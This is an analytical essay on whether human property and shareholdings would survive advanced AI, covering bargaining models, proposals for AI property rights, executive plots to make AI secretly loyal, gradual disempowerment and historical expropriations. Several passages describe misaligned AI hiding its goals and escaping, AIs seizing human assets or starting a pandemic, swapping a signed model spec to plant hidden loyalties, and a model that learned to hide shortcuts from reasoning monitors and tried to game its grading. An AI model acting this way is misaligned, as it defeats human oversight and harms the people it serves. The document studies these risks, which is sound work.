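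Another remedy is to make sure that AI systems would still lose a lot in a conflict. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, because even a moderate chance of destruction adds to the AI's expected loss. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems much more than it would hurt people. In the example, a threat that added 25 to the AI's loss from conflict would raise it from 5 to 30 and make the AI indifferent again.

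The value of trade can also fall. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, since human workers don't run on chips and their work would free computing time for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it competes with people, who need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein admit that such a system would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve. If trade were worth only 0.2 per period, its total value would be 4, and the AI would do better by fighting whenever its losses from conflict were below 46.

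### Peace on the stronger side's terms

People could avoid a war with AI systems and still lose much of their property. Salib and Goldstein borrow an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives them at least that much. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it expects 76% from a war and people expect 4%. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but it would leave people with between 4% and 24% of everything, even if the treaty were legal and every later contract were honored.

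This problem came up in the response to Matthew Barnett, who also favours giving AI systems legal freedom. Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects some misaligned systems to appear before any system is strong enough to take over the world. People could shut down or modify such a system at any time, so it would have good reason to hide its goals and try to escape. If it could own property and earn money openly, it could pursue those goals without deceiving anyone. He sees little downside to this if alignment turns out to be easy, because aligned systems could give their income to people. He would combine legal freedom with precautions against systems that misbehave anyway.

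One reader compared giving AIs property rights to stopping burglary by handing money to burglars. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it may own property, and still more if it also secretly starts a pandemic that kills its human competitors. Wherever the law draws the line, some system would gain by crossing it. Barnett had cited political scientists who attribute war to failed bargaining, since two rational sides can usually find a deal they both prefer to fighting. The reader replied that such a deal might amount to extortion, with people repeatedly paying the AI not to harm them.

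Barnett answered that people also have conflicting wishes, and most still obey the law because they seldom gain from crime. He conceded that rights would not restrain an AI that wanted theft for its own sake, but thought such goals would be rare. His argument works as long as the law can catch and punish a cheat. As he says, a paperclip-making AI of roughly human ability would gain little from fraud if it risked being switched off. But the reader's pandemic example is about a system that thinks it might not get caught.

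### A stake in the system

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, considers a future in which human labour is useless and people live entirely on income from what they own. He thinks AI systems with property of their own would still leave people's property alone, because each would fear losing its own next. His argument doesn't depend on AI systems wanting anything that people sell.

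Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide their property, and they would easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would begin to doubt that their own property was safe, and would work and invest less. He concludes that secure property is a convention people keep because others keep it, and that it needs neither shared values nor a balance of force.

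This can be added to the repeated game. Suppose the AI also earns 3 per period from trading with other AI systems, worth 60 in total, and could now seize human assets at a cost of only 5. If the seizure made those systems wary enough to halve their trade with it, the AI would lose another 30. Its net gain would be 15, less than the 20 it gets from trading with people, so it would not seize their assets. But in Assadi's scenario people have nothing to sell, so the AI loses no trade with them by robbing them. Seizure then pays unless the other systems withdraw more than 45 of the 60 in trade, even though they were not harmed themselves.

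Assadi considers three arrangements that might replace the present one. A single superintelligence that needed nobody would have no use for property law, and he accepts that his argument fails in that case. He puts the chance of software improving itself into such a lead at 5–10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it did so and the AI would have to produce all its own training data. He expects instead a long period in which AI systems are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, and so have to work within human institutions. Part of his evidence is that the models of early 2026 struggled with online shopping and booking flights, but evidence of that kind goes out of date quickly.

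AI systems that were very good at cooperating might also agree to share everything among themselves. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make this possible, because rational parties still fail to agree when each hides what it knows or cannot commit to keeping its promises. Two systems might jointly build a third to enforce their deal, but one of them could secretly plant a weakness in the enforcer.

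The remaining possibility, which Lermen predicts, is that only AI systems would have property. Assadi thinks it would be arbitrary to draw a line between AI and people if the two were mixed together in thousands of companies. He argues that denying AI systems any rights would give them a common grievance and make that line much more obvious.

Daniel Filan pressed him on these points in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety. Filan suggested that an obvious alternative was to draw the line between those who still do useful work and those who don't. A working AI could then support taking property from idle humans without feeling threatened. Assadi replied that today's best system becomes obsolete when a better one arrives, and would then live off its savings just as people would. Taking property from those who no longer do useful work would therefore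 be dangerous, he argued, for anyone who expected to become obsolete.

This answer works only if AI progress continues and newer systems really differ from older ones. Filan thought this plausible but raised the case of a top group of AI systems that never expects to be replaced. Suppose it does 60% of the work, weaker AI systems do 40% and people do none. Assadi said that if the top group robbed people, the weaker systems might strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the top group could seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of itself on them, whereas a conqueror of Alaska could not fill it with copies of himself. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own data centres, and that small models may always be the cheapest choice for simple, repetitive work.

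They also argued about whether AI systems might disregard people's property, as people disregard that of much less intelligent animals. Assadi, borrowing a point from the researcher Katja Grace, said that people would happily hire ants to clean pipes if ants could understand the offer, and that people can already understand trade. He added that a man selling ice cream on a beach understands little of how Amazon works but is in no danger of being robbed by it. Filan answered that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi thought the difference was that pigs have never taken part in a system of mutual restraint, while people would start out in the same legal system as the AI.

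The ice-cream seller is safe partly because a state would stop Amazon from robbing him. The comparison therefore supports Assadi's argument only if something would protect property in the same way when the strongest parties are AI systems. He hopes the systems would police one another, but Filan worried that they might sometimes fail. If each of 100 powerful systems independently had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. After one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that such a chain reaction was possible and called it somewhat concerning.

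Assadi's impression, when asked for a number, was that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10% if AI systems had property rights and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributed a large part of the remaining risk to the sudden arrival of one dominant system. He also granted that the stronger side in past conquests sometimes gained by taking part of what others owned, and he expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions.

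### If every right were respected

AI property rights would also take something from the shareholders they were meant to protect, because AI developers would lose their most valuable asset. Assadi told Filan that people could still own land, chip makers, data companies and AI developers, but they would no longer own the AI systems themselves, just as nobody now owns slaves.

Filan had wondered in an earlier episode whether such proposals were really a way to pause AI development, since a company might not pay to train a system that could leave and keep its wages. Assadi answers that companies would train systems that wanted to pay them back. He counts this as an advantage because the profit from alignment would go to the company that achieved it. As a compromise, the law could give the developer part of each system's earnings. If that share were 10%, a system that cost $10 billion to train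 would have to earn $100 billion above its running costs before the developer broke even.

Filan replied that a company able to make its AI hand over its wages could probably make it do anything else, and would hardly need property rights. Assadi said the first systems would probably be easy to align but later generations might drift from their makers' intentions. Rights granted early would by then be established law. For an investor, this means AI shares pay best while alignment works and depend on the goodwill of AI systems afterwards.

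AI systems that kept their wages would invest them. Suppose every 100 units of capital produce 30 units of output a year, AI systems do all the work, and people own all the capital at the start. The AI systems reinvest all their income, while people spend half of theirs and reinvest the rest. The result depends on the share of output paid to the AI systems as wages. The standard formula gives labour two thirds.

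| Part of output paid to AI systems as wages | People's share of capital after 10 years | After 20 years | People's wealth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 14% | 1.7% | 2.7 times the starting level |
| 5% | 80% | 46% | 14 times the starting level |

In both rows, nobody steals anything and people end up richer. Assadi expects AI systems to eventually control most property almost regardless of what people decide, because the systems will earn more and invest it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a gain that goes to an independent AI system affects the incomes of a country's people in the same way as a gain that goes to a foreign owner. Its case for spreading capital among citizens assumes that AI is aligned with people.

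Salib and Goldstein make a similar comparison in asking whether AI systems would be safe without the vote. Foreign companies and immigrants usually cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would end the trade that made them welcome. People who owned 2% of an economy run by AI systems would be in the same position as these foreigners, but with less to offer in trade.

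Which row of the table is closer to the truth depends partly on how freely AI systems can be copied. Free copying would push an AI worker's wage down to its running cost, and most of that money would go to the owners of the chips and power stations, who would at first be people. Salib and Goldstein want to stop AI systems from copying themselves freely, because a fast-growing population of them could overturn the balance of power. This would also make AI workers scarcer and raise their wages, so a rule meant to prevent AI systems from seizing human property by force could speed up a peaceful decline in the human share of total wealth.

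## Whether people in charge of obedient AI would keep existing ownership

Suppose alignment works and AI systems do what people tell them. Whether shares kept their value would then depend on the people giving the orders.

### Scott Alexander's case for continuity

In the discussion of Lermen's essay, *on owning galaxies*, Scott Alexander starts his case from the specification, or spec, a document in which AI companies publish the rules they train AI to follow. Current models follow it imperfectly. Alexander thinks that if people survive superintelligence, one reason may be that developers kept at this method until it worked.

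A spec contains instructions like those a manager would give a good remote worker, such as to serve customers well, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and defer to some kind of corporate board that can change the rules. Alexander expects governments to get themselves added to that board once they notice what AI means for national security. He also thinks developers will have little time to invent another kind of alignment as AI advances from good remote worker to superintelligence.

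Money could then keep its value for ordinary reasons. The people running AI companies and governments are mostly rich and want the present order to last. Anyone who wanted to abolish property would have to organise a revolution during the transition, which would be as hard as at any other time. Officials would ask their law-abiding AI systems how to avoid disaster and get very good advice, and the new economy would grow out of the old one.

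Alexander defends this only as one of many possible scenarios. His Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes the futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. He jokes that even then nobody need worry, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His serious point is that a tiny part of such a fortune would make everyone else rich, but this assumes that people who own galaxies would still feel generous towards strangers.

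A law-abiding AI would protect owners less than one might expect. One of Alexander's critics pointed out that OpenAI's spec tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. A model trained that way would refuse to steal shares, but it would not necessarily stop others from taking them. It would also obey a new law that cancelled the shares.

Alexander thinks something like that is fairly likely. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that voters who tolerate rich people while the economy needs them might be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". If the economy and every fortune grew 30% a year, a 5% yearly wealth tax would leave a fortune with about 8% of its original share of the economy after 50 years, though its owner would still be enormously richer.

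The argument that nobody will have time to rebuild society also depends on a fast transition. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", partly to keep power from concentrating in a few companies and countries. Development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Americans would vote for a president two or three times in that decade, which is plenty of time to change who owns what.

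### Whether a chief executive could ignore the board

Lermen asked whether a chief executive who had aligned a powerful AI to himself would step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. Hardly anyone in the discussion thought he would, but participants disagreed about whether he could get such an AI.

After hearing people try to work out how Sam Altman might secretly retrain ChatGPT to follow his personal wishes, Alexander concluded that it would be very hard. Altman would first have to replace OpenAI's alignment staff, which would make people ask why. The replacements would have to be loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world. They would then need to spend months altering every important model without anyone telling the government. The plan would also fail unless OpenAI was far ahead of every other company and country. He added that two or three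 earlier alignment teams had criticised Altman, left and founded competitors, which suggests that he doesn't command that kind of loyalty from his staff.

He compared the plan to a hospital chief who wants his staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. He also thought the motive was weak, since a man on course to become a trillionaire would be risking prison.

One reader answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to the right posts, and that a trillion dollars is nothing next to ruling everything. The second point depends on how a person values wealth. Someone who thought $500 trillion was exactly 500 times as good as $1 trillion would give up a guaranteed $1 trillion for any chance above 0.2% of owning all the world's wealth. Most people would not, because they could hardly spend the first trillion, but people who want power may reason differently.

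Alexander's argument depends even more on the number of people who would have to keep quiet. If a plot needs 30 people and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 4%. If it needs three people, the chance is about 73%. A leader can improve these odds by picking loyal subordinates or handing the work to machines. Alexander acknowledged that a plotter could wait until AI systems did most alignment research, but he thought this would require implausible assumptions about who would have permission to do what.

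*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project that Alexander helped to write, describes a plot that would need very few people. If the spec tells models to obey the chief executive, he can order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* says this would probably not be illegal, so training the first generation to follow the law might not prevent it. A commenter on Lermen's essay described a more mundane route, in which the official spec is whatever document appears on the company's website with a valid digital signature. Anyone who held the signing key and could upload files could then replace the spec at the right moment, and each step in setting this up would look harmless.

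Companies can defend against this. *AI 2027* suggests training research AIs to obey people in general but refuse to help change the goals of future AIs without approval, and training military AIs to stay out of a constitutional crisis. L Rudolf L expects AI to make armies easier to control centrally, because a commander will no longer need thousands of soldiers to cooperate. But he notes that engineers can write limits on orders into software, where before there were only social norms, and he isn't sure which effect will be larger.

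A different reader thought Alexander was guarding against the wrong threat. A chief executive might find it hard to turn the AI against the rest of the company, but the whole company could more easily turn it against the rest of the world. The staff would have no reason to blow the whistle if they all expected to gain. The reader also thought a published spec would be a poor safeguard, since companies have lied before when it benefited them.

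An executive acting alone would be robbing shareholders, whereas a company acting together might make them rich at everyone else's expense. But the company would still need a reason to share the proceeds with passive investors, who would have contributed nothing to the plot.

### How wealth survives in AI 2027

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the fullest account of how money might last while control went elsewhere. *AI 2027* presents this ending as a best guess at how humans could stay in charge, but does not recommend it and says that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

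In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is misaligned. An Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain managers votes 6–4 to slow down. To protect the company's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The rival CEOs agree in return for concessions, including a place in the project. So even in a future where wealth persists, investors in the second-best AI company would own part of a company that no longer had an AGI project.

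The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. To restrain one another, the members require the whole committee to approve any change to the spec and let every member read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help with a plot.

In one scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2028 and private property survives. By 2029, people who held the right AI shares have become billionaires and some billionaires have become trillionaires. A basic income covers everyone's needs, though few people can afford a penthouse in Manhattan. However rich a tycoon becomes, he still ranks below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Nearly all government revenue will soon come from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps nationalising them.

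Shareholders have no part in dividing up space. The American AI and a misaligned Chinese one negotiate directly, and the American one gets most of the resources because its side is stronger. The two AIs then have all the advanced chips in both countries replaced with ones that can only run an AI built to enforce the deal. An investor who wanted a galaxy would have to get it from whoever commanded the American AI.

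The authors do not think the committee can hold this power for long without using it. Once the public understood the situation, it would demand control, and the committee would have to give way or end democracy. Members who wanted power spread widely might go to Congress or the press. Others might hold on out of ambition, or out of fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their old crimes. The authors find both outcomes plausible and expect members to know by 2030 which one is happening, even if nobody outside can tell.

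### Whether a new elite would use the old share register

One reader of the exchange had assumed that the committee replaced the shareholders. He compared it to the barbarian lords who replaced Roman patricians and the industrialists who replaced the landed gentry, and said that newly powerful groups often use a change in technology to push out the old elite. Alexander replied that Altman could never act alone and would need much of the existing system, including business leaders who might be among OpenAI's largest shareholders. Once enough of those people were involved, Alexander said, they would probably keep money for the same reasons they keep it now.

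In his reply, Alexander makes a good case that some form of wealth would last, but a weaker case that ordinary shareholders would keep theirs. The group in charge of the AI would have reason to protect the people whose help it needed, but a retired teacher who owns OpenAI stock through a pension fund has nothing to offer it. If the group compensated its allies in some other way, it could stop honoring the share register without losing any support.

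Another participant, who expected a superintelligence to ignore property rights in more than 90% of cases, described one way existing ownership might survive. In his scenario, a company's leaders build an obedient superintelligence and use it to disable rivals and calm governments. They then disagree about what to do with the universe, so they divide it and train the next systems to enforce the boundaries. Existing shares might be a convenient way to decide the size of each portion, particularly if the leaders were directors who felt responsible to shareholders. He put the chance of a future close to present-day ownership at about 1–2%.

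The argument depends on shares being a focal point, an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to pick it. Tomas Bjartur, whose post on X had provoked this reply, doubted that they would be, because the conspirators would own very different numbers of shares and most of the gains from respecting the share register would go to people outside the conspiracy. Suppose ten people controlled the AI and together owned 5% of the company. They would get 5% between them if they honoured the register, but 10% each if they ignored it and split everything equally. In *AI 2027* about half the committee are officials, who might own no shares and would have even less reason to choose the register.

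Lermen thought the circle would have to be tiny, perhaps a single person, because any member could otherwise use the AI to get rid of the others. The committee's open records are meant to stop members from doing this. If the records failed, the final division would depend on who moved first.

Founders who already hold a majority of votes, as Anthropic's do, would have less need to break the rules, since the rules already favour them. They could leave the record of who owns shares unchanged and decide everything else themselves.

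AI that served everyone might be no better for investors. Lermen saw no reason why a system that acted in humanity's interests would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. Alexander agreed that such a system might level out inequality, perhaps after giving rich people a generation or two to enjoy their status so that they did not feel robbed. But he doubted that anyone would build one, because companies and governments would always want their AI to follow them, and even selfless developers would want an off switch in case they had made a mistake.

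Shareholders should probably hope he is right, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want AGI to benefit humanity. An AI that took that promise literally would have to consider whether paying all profits to current shareholders was the best way to keep it. Investors therefore depend on developers being able to make AI obedient and choosing not to make it impartial.

### When states no longer need their people

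The dangers discussed so far come from particular people with a plan, but L Rudolf L describes one that doesn't require a plot. He argues that states have treated people comparatively well since the industrial revolution partly because this made the states stronger. A competitive state needed skilled workers, efficient markets and a middle class that could buy things, and it gained from letting scientists and artists work freely. People could strike, soldiers could refuse to fight, and citizens could argue that if the government invested in them, the country would be stronger in ten years.

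AI that replaces labour removes these reasons. Rudolf thinks the incentives might still be better than under feudalism, when lords gained by taking as much from peasants as they could without killing them. With AI, people would be irrelevant rather than a resource to exploit. But a state that spent less on people and more on AI would grow faster than one that did the opposite, and competition could push kinder states to do the same.

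Rudolf worries mainly about influence, since he thinks material comfort would be cheap to provide. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to the rest of the world, the gift would reach $500,000 per person after their fortunes had doubled about 16 times, which would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. But people would depend on the goodwill of states or AI owners and have no way to compel their support. Rudolf regards democracy as people's best protection, but he notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, while 27% live in closed autocracies.

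*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this to the whole of society. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need human workers, soldiers and officials to function. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. As AI replaces people, both influences weaken, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Companies that don't insist on human oversight outcompete those that do, then use their profits to lobby for looser rules.

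They trace the change in the state through taxes, force and law. If a government gets $60 of every $100 in revenue from taxing wages, a policy that ruined a tenth of its workers would cost it about $6. If taxes on AI company profits replaced most of that revenue and wages brought in only $5, the same policy would cost 50 cents. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and governments avoid harming the families they recruit from, but AI systems would have no such families. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, people might need an AI's help to understand their own rights.

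Their closest real examples are rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. Such governments face less pressure from citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Rudolf's best case is a much richer and more unequal Norway, in which everyone lives well and nobody's position changes. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so it supports the hope that institutions can outlast the incentives that helped to build them. It is weaker evidence about a world in which the state no longer needs people, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers.

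Neither argument is mainly about property. Kulveit and colleagues even suppose, in their milder outcome, that people could live comfortably on income from capital while losing their say over the economy. But the same reasoning can apply to shareholders. Governments protect investors partly because companies need their money. Once AI companies can build new data centres and power stations from their own earnings, a government would need the machines but not their owners. It could transfer the shares to itself or its supporters without losing output, provided this did not scare off investors it still needed. Owners would then be safe only while they were useful to the government in some other way, as favoured families are in many oil states.

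The argument is persuasive about incentives but less so about how people would respond as those incentives changed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. If mass unemployment led to strikes or an election won by opponents of AI, progress might stop while the state still needed workers and soldiers. People who could see the trend would have good reason to act early, when a strike would still hurt. They might also use that time to secure a lasting claim on the proceeds, for example through universal basic capital. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect the pressures on the economy, culture and state to reinforce one another and make such resistance harder. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

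### What is known about current models

All of this assumes obedient AI, which developers cannot yet show they have. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because those models could not do enough damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

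Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second assessment, which covered AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rates catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A safety case that depends on models being weak becomes less convincing as models get stronger.

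The first review has little bearing on whether AI would respect owners, because it concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. A test for disobedience could miss a model that faithfully helped a chief executive lock out the board, because that model would be following instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does claim that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. This claim presumably covers secret loyalties, but it takes up less than a page of a chapter more than 60 pages long.

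Google has evidence on how much people can learn by reading a model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which engineers penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, and Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write there.

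*AI 2027* relies on readable reasoning to catch the plots described above, and says that hidden loyalties become much harder to disguise once models think in plain English. Google's result suggests that training can weaken this check by accident, so a plotter who controls training might weaken it on purpose. But the model in Google's run was hiding shortcuts on its tasks, and a secret loyalty might be easier or harder to hide. Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

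To test directly whether a model obeys its owners, researchers could give it conflicting orders from a chief executive, a board and a court, along with the means to carry out any of them, and record whose orders it followed. They would then have to repeat the test after people with a stake in the result had retrained the model.

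## What happened to property in past upheavals

Both sides of the argument about AI and property appeal to history. Lermen argues that power beats ownership, and asks why the Spanish would not simply have taken gold from the Aztecs, who were rich but weaker. Assadi thinks that conquerors have usually left people a good deal of their property, and that governments that abolish private property soon have to bring it back.

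These readings are easier to test if we separate an owner's legal claim, the worth of that claim and the standing of the owner's family. A legal claim survives if some authority still recognises the title or the share. The claim keeps its relative worth only if its value grows about as fast as other people's wealth. A family can lose everything it owns and still keep its standing, with better schooling and jobs than its neighbours. Anyone who buys AI shares is counting on the claim and its worth, but the most careful studies of dispossessed families mainly measure standing.

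### Conquest

The Spanish did take the Aztecs' gold. Assadi replies that neither the Conquistadors nor the Mongols took everything from the peoples they conquered, and that some Indian royal houses held on to their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. Neither he nor Lermen gives figures, so their examples don't show how much conquered people usually kept. They do suggest that the people who kept property were those who helped the conquerors, because conquerors who were short of men had reason to protect their helpers' property. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala, a native rival of the Aztecs, and the British ruled much of India through local princes.

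Assadi's clearest case of a conqueror gaining by taking everything is Tasmania in the 19th century. Europeans killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in a colonial war, sent the few survivors to a penal colony and took the island. Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania, though Assadi says the population died out. In his account, there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, and the two peoples shared no legal system. He concludes that AI systems would be most likely to take human property if a separate and extremely powerful AI society met human society suddenly.

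The Cherokees fit Assadi's theory less well. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers out. He adds that the removal also hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars with them got worse. His theory predicts this harm, but the prospect of it did not stop the removal.

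### Revolution in Russia and China

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without paying its owners, requisitioned crops from peasants and banned private trade. Their 1919 programme promised steps towards abolishing money. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that socialism would rule within half a year, but the economy collapsed and Lenin retreated within a few years. Assadi concludes from this and other cases that every complex economy that works depends on secure property. He points out that the Soviet Union went on to accept limited property rights, that China combines a large state sector with extreme capitalism, and that the Nordic social democrats gave up their plans to abolish money and private property before they won power.

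Assadi's pattern is about property in general, and the people who had owned Russian factories in 1916 gained nothing from Lenin's retreat. Investors in Russia's stock market lost everything in 1917, as did investors in China's in 1949, according to the trade publication Investment Officer. Both countries opened stock markets again in the early 1990s, but the old shares stayed worthless. The pattern therefore suggests that somebody would probably own the data centres after an upheaval, but it gives today's owners of AI shares little reason to expect that they would be the ones.

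China's pre-revolutionary elite families recovered more than Chinese shares did. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Through Revolutions*, used digitised county gazetteers (local histories) and modern household data to follow families through the Communist and Cultural Revolutions. The grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned about 17% more than other people of their generation, according to the first version of the paper, though the estimate changed in later drafts. The state had taken the families' land, so the advantage must have been passed on some other way, and Alesina and colleagues point to the values that parents taught, such as attitudes to education and hard work. The 17% earnings gap is far smaller than the gap between a landlord and a farm labourer before 1949, so the families kept only part of their standing.

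Taking land also helped China's new rulers build political support. *Land Reform and Political Recruitment* (Hao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared counties that carried out land reform at different times and found that the reform significantly increased the number of Communist Party members and local branches. It also broke up the institutions through which the old elite had held power. A government that needs many supporters may protect the property of useful people, as conquerors did, but it may also rob a few rich people to win over many poor ones.

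### When the law abolished one kind of asset

The American Civil War ended property in people and left most other kinds of property intact. In 1860 enslaved people made up about half of the wealth of the white South. Their owners, about a fifth of white households, valued them at $2.7 billion, more than half of a year's national output. Emancipation cancelled all of that wealth and, outside Washington, D.C., Southern slaveholders received no compensation. It gave enslaved people back the lives and labour their owners had claimed, so the owners' loss was not a loss to everyone, as a factory fire would be.

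There was almost no sign of the coming emancipation in slave prices, which more than doubled during the 1850s and rose twice as fast as land prices. Some buyers expected the South to win any war, and others expected compensation even after a defeat, since Britain had raised £20 million for its slaveholders in 1833. When slave prices fell in early 1861, they fell no further for children than for adults, although a buyer would need to own a child for many years to recover the price. Economists have taken this as a sign that buyers feared the disruption of war more than the loss of their property rights.

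In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) measured how slaveholders' families fared after emancipation. They compared white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different assets, some more in enslaved people and others more in land, livestock or trade. They used linked census records to follow about 200,000 household heads to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940.

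Many records gave only initials, so Ager and colleagues often could not tell directly who had owned slaves. They instead used surnames that were common among large slaveholders in a given county. Near the top of the wealth distribution, 40% of households with such surnames matched the official list of slaveholders, against 20% of other households. Census linking finds only about half of true matches, so the real figures were probably 80% and 40%. In 1870 the households with slaveholding surnames had 15% less wealth than the others. If a 40-percentage-point gap in slave ownership corresponds to a 15% loss, owning slaves rather than other assets cost a family about 38% of its wealth (15 ÷ 0.4).

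Yet by 1900 the sons had caught up. If half of wealth came from inheritance, as it did in 1900 by one estimate, the sons of households with slaveholding surnames should have been at least 5% to 8% poorer than sons of equally rich families. Ager and colleagues found no such gap, and sons from the richest tenth of families were slightly ahead. The grandsons were 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to have white-collar jobs in 1940. In the version published in the American Economic Review, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) are more cautious, writing that the sons had "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had caught up, but not that they had pulled ahead.

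The evidence for the sons is also indirect, because the census stopped asking about wealth after 1870 and the researchers had to estimate each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. In these estimates, a planter's son who farmed with large debts would look as rich as a neighbour who farmed with none. The study shows that the families regained their place in society, but not that they regained a particular amount of money.

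Slaveholding families seem to have recovered their wealth after the Civil War mainly through connections. Their sons tended to marry daughters of slaveholding families that had lost less. In North Carolina, more than 60% of mill owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. Edward Copelan, a planter's son from Georgia, left farming to work as a clerk and became a successful merchant. Former slaveholders also lobbied for laws that restricted the movement of freed people and gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Leah Boustan made what she called a "really heroic" comparison with Silicon Valley. She suggested that if a shock stripped Silicon Valley's owners of half their wealth, their families might draw on friends who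 had lost less, as planters' families did.

After the American Civil War, most Southern landowners kept their titles, since proposals to confiscate and redistribute their estates had failed by 1866. But by 1870 land prices had fallen by 60% in the five main cotton states and by 15% in the rest of the South. White Southerners of all kinds then held at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of that loss carried over to their sons and a tenth to their grandsons. The slaveholders' sons caught up with their neighbours, although the South as a whole had fallen behind the North.

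### Stock markets that closed or collapsed

People who expect investments to survive AGI can point to more than a century of good returns on shares. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calculate that a dollar invested in American shares in 1900, with dividends reinvested, had grown 3,296-fold after inflation by the end of 2025, or 6.6% a year. Shares also beat bonds and cash in all 21 countries with continuous records.

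Studying only countries with continuous market records leaves out those whose markets were wiped out, an error called survivorship bias. According to Morningstar (2020), an investor in 1900 could reasonably have thought that Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and Argentina all had good prospects, but most investors in Germany, Japan and Russia would have lost their claims outright. Morningstar also mentions early Chinese railway bonds, whose price records were almost certainly destroyed. Researchers have to leave such bonds out or assume that investors lost everything.

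*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collects share prices for 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, the best of any country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8%. Over those 75 years, prices would grow about 24-fold at the American rate and less than twofold at the median rate. Both figures leave out dividends, so shareholders did better. The median is also sensitive to the method. An earlier draft (Goetzmann and Jorion, 1997) put it at about 1.5%, but even at that rate prices would have grown only about threefold.

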